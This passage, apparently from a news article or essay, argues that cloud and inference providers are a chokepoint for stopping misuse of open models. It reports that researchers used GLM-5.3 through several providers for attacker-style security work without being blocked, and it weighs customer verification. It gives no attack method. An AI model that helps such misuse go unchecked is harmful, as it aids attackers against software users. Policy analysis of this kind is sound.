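Companies that rent out computers or run open models for customers are a more promising place to stop misuse, because few people can run the largest models at home. These companies currently do little to prevent it. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and none blocked the work. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Blocking all such work would also hinder people repairing software, so providers would probably need to verify their customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.

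This chokepoint may not last for any given model. If the pattern Epoch AI found in 2025 continues, within about a year a home computer will be able to run a model as capable as one that needs rented servers today.
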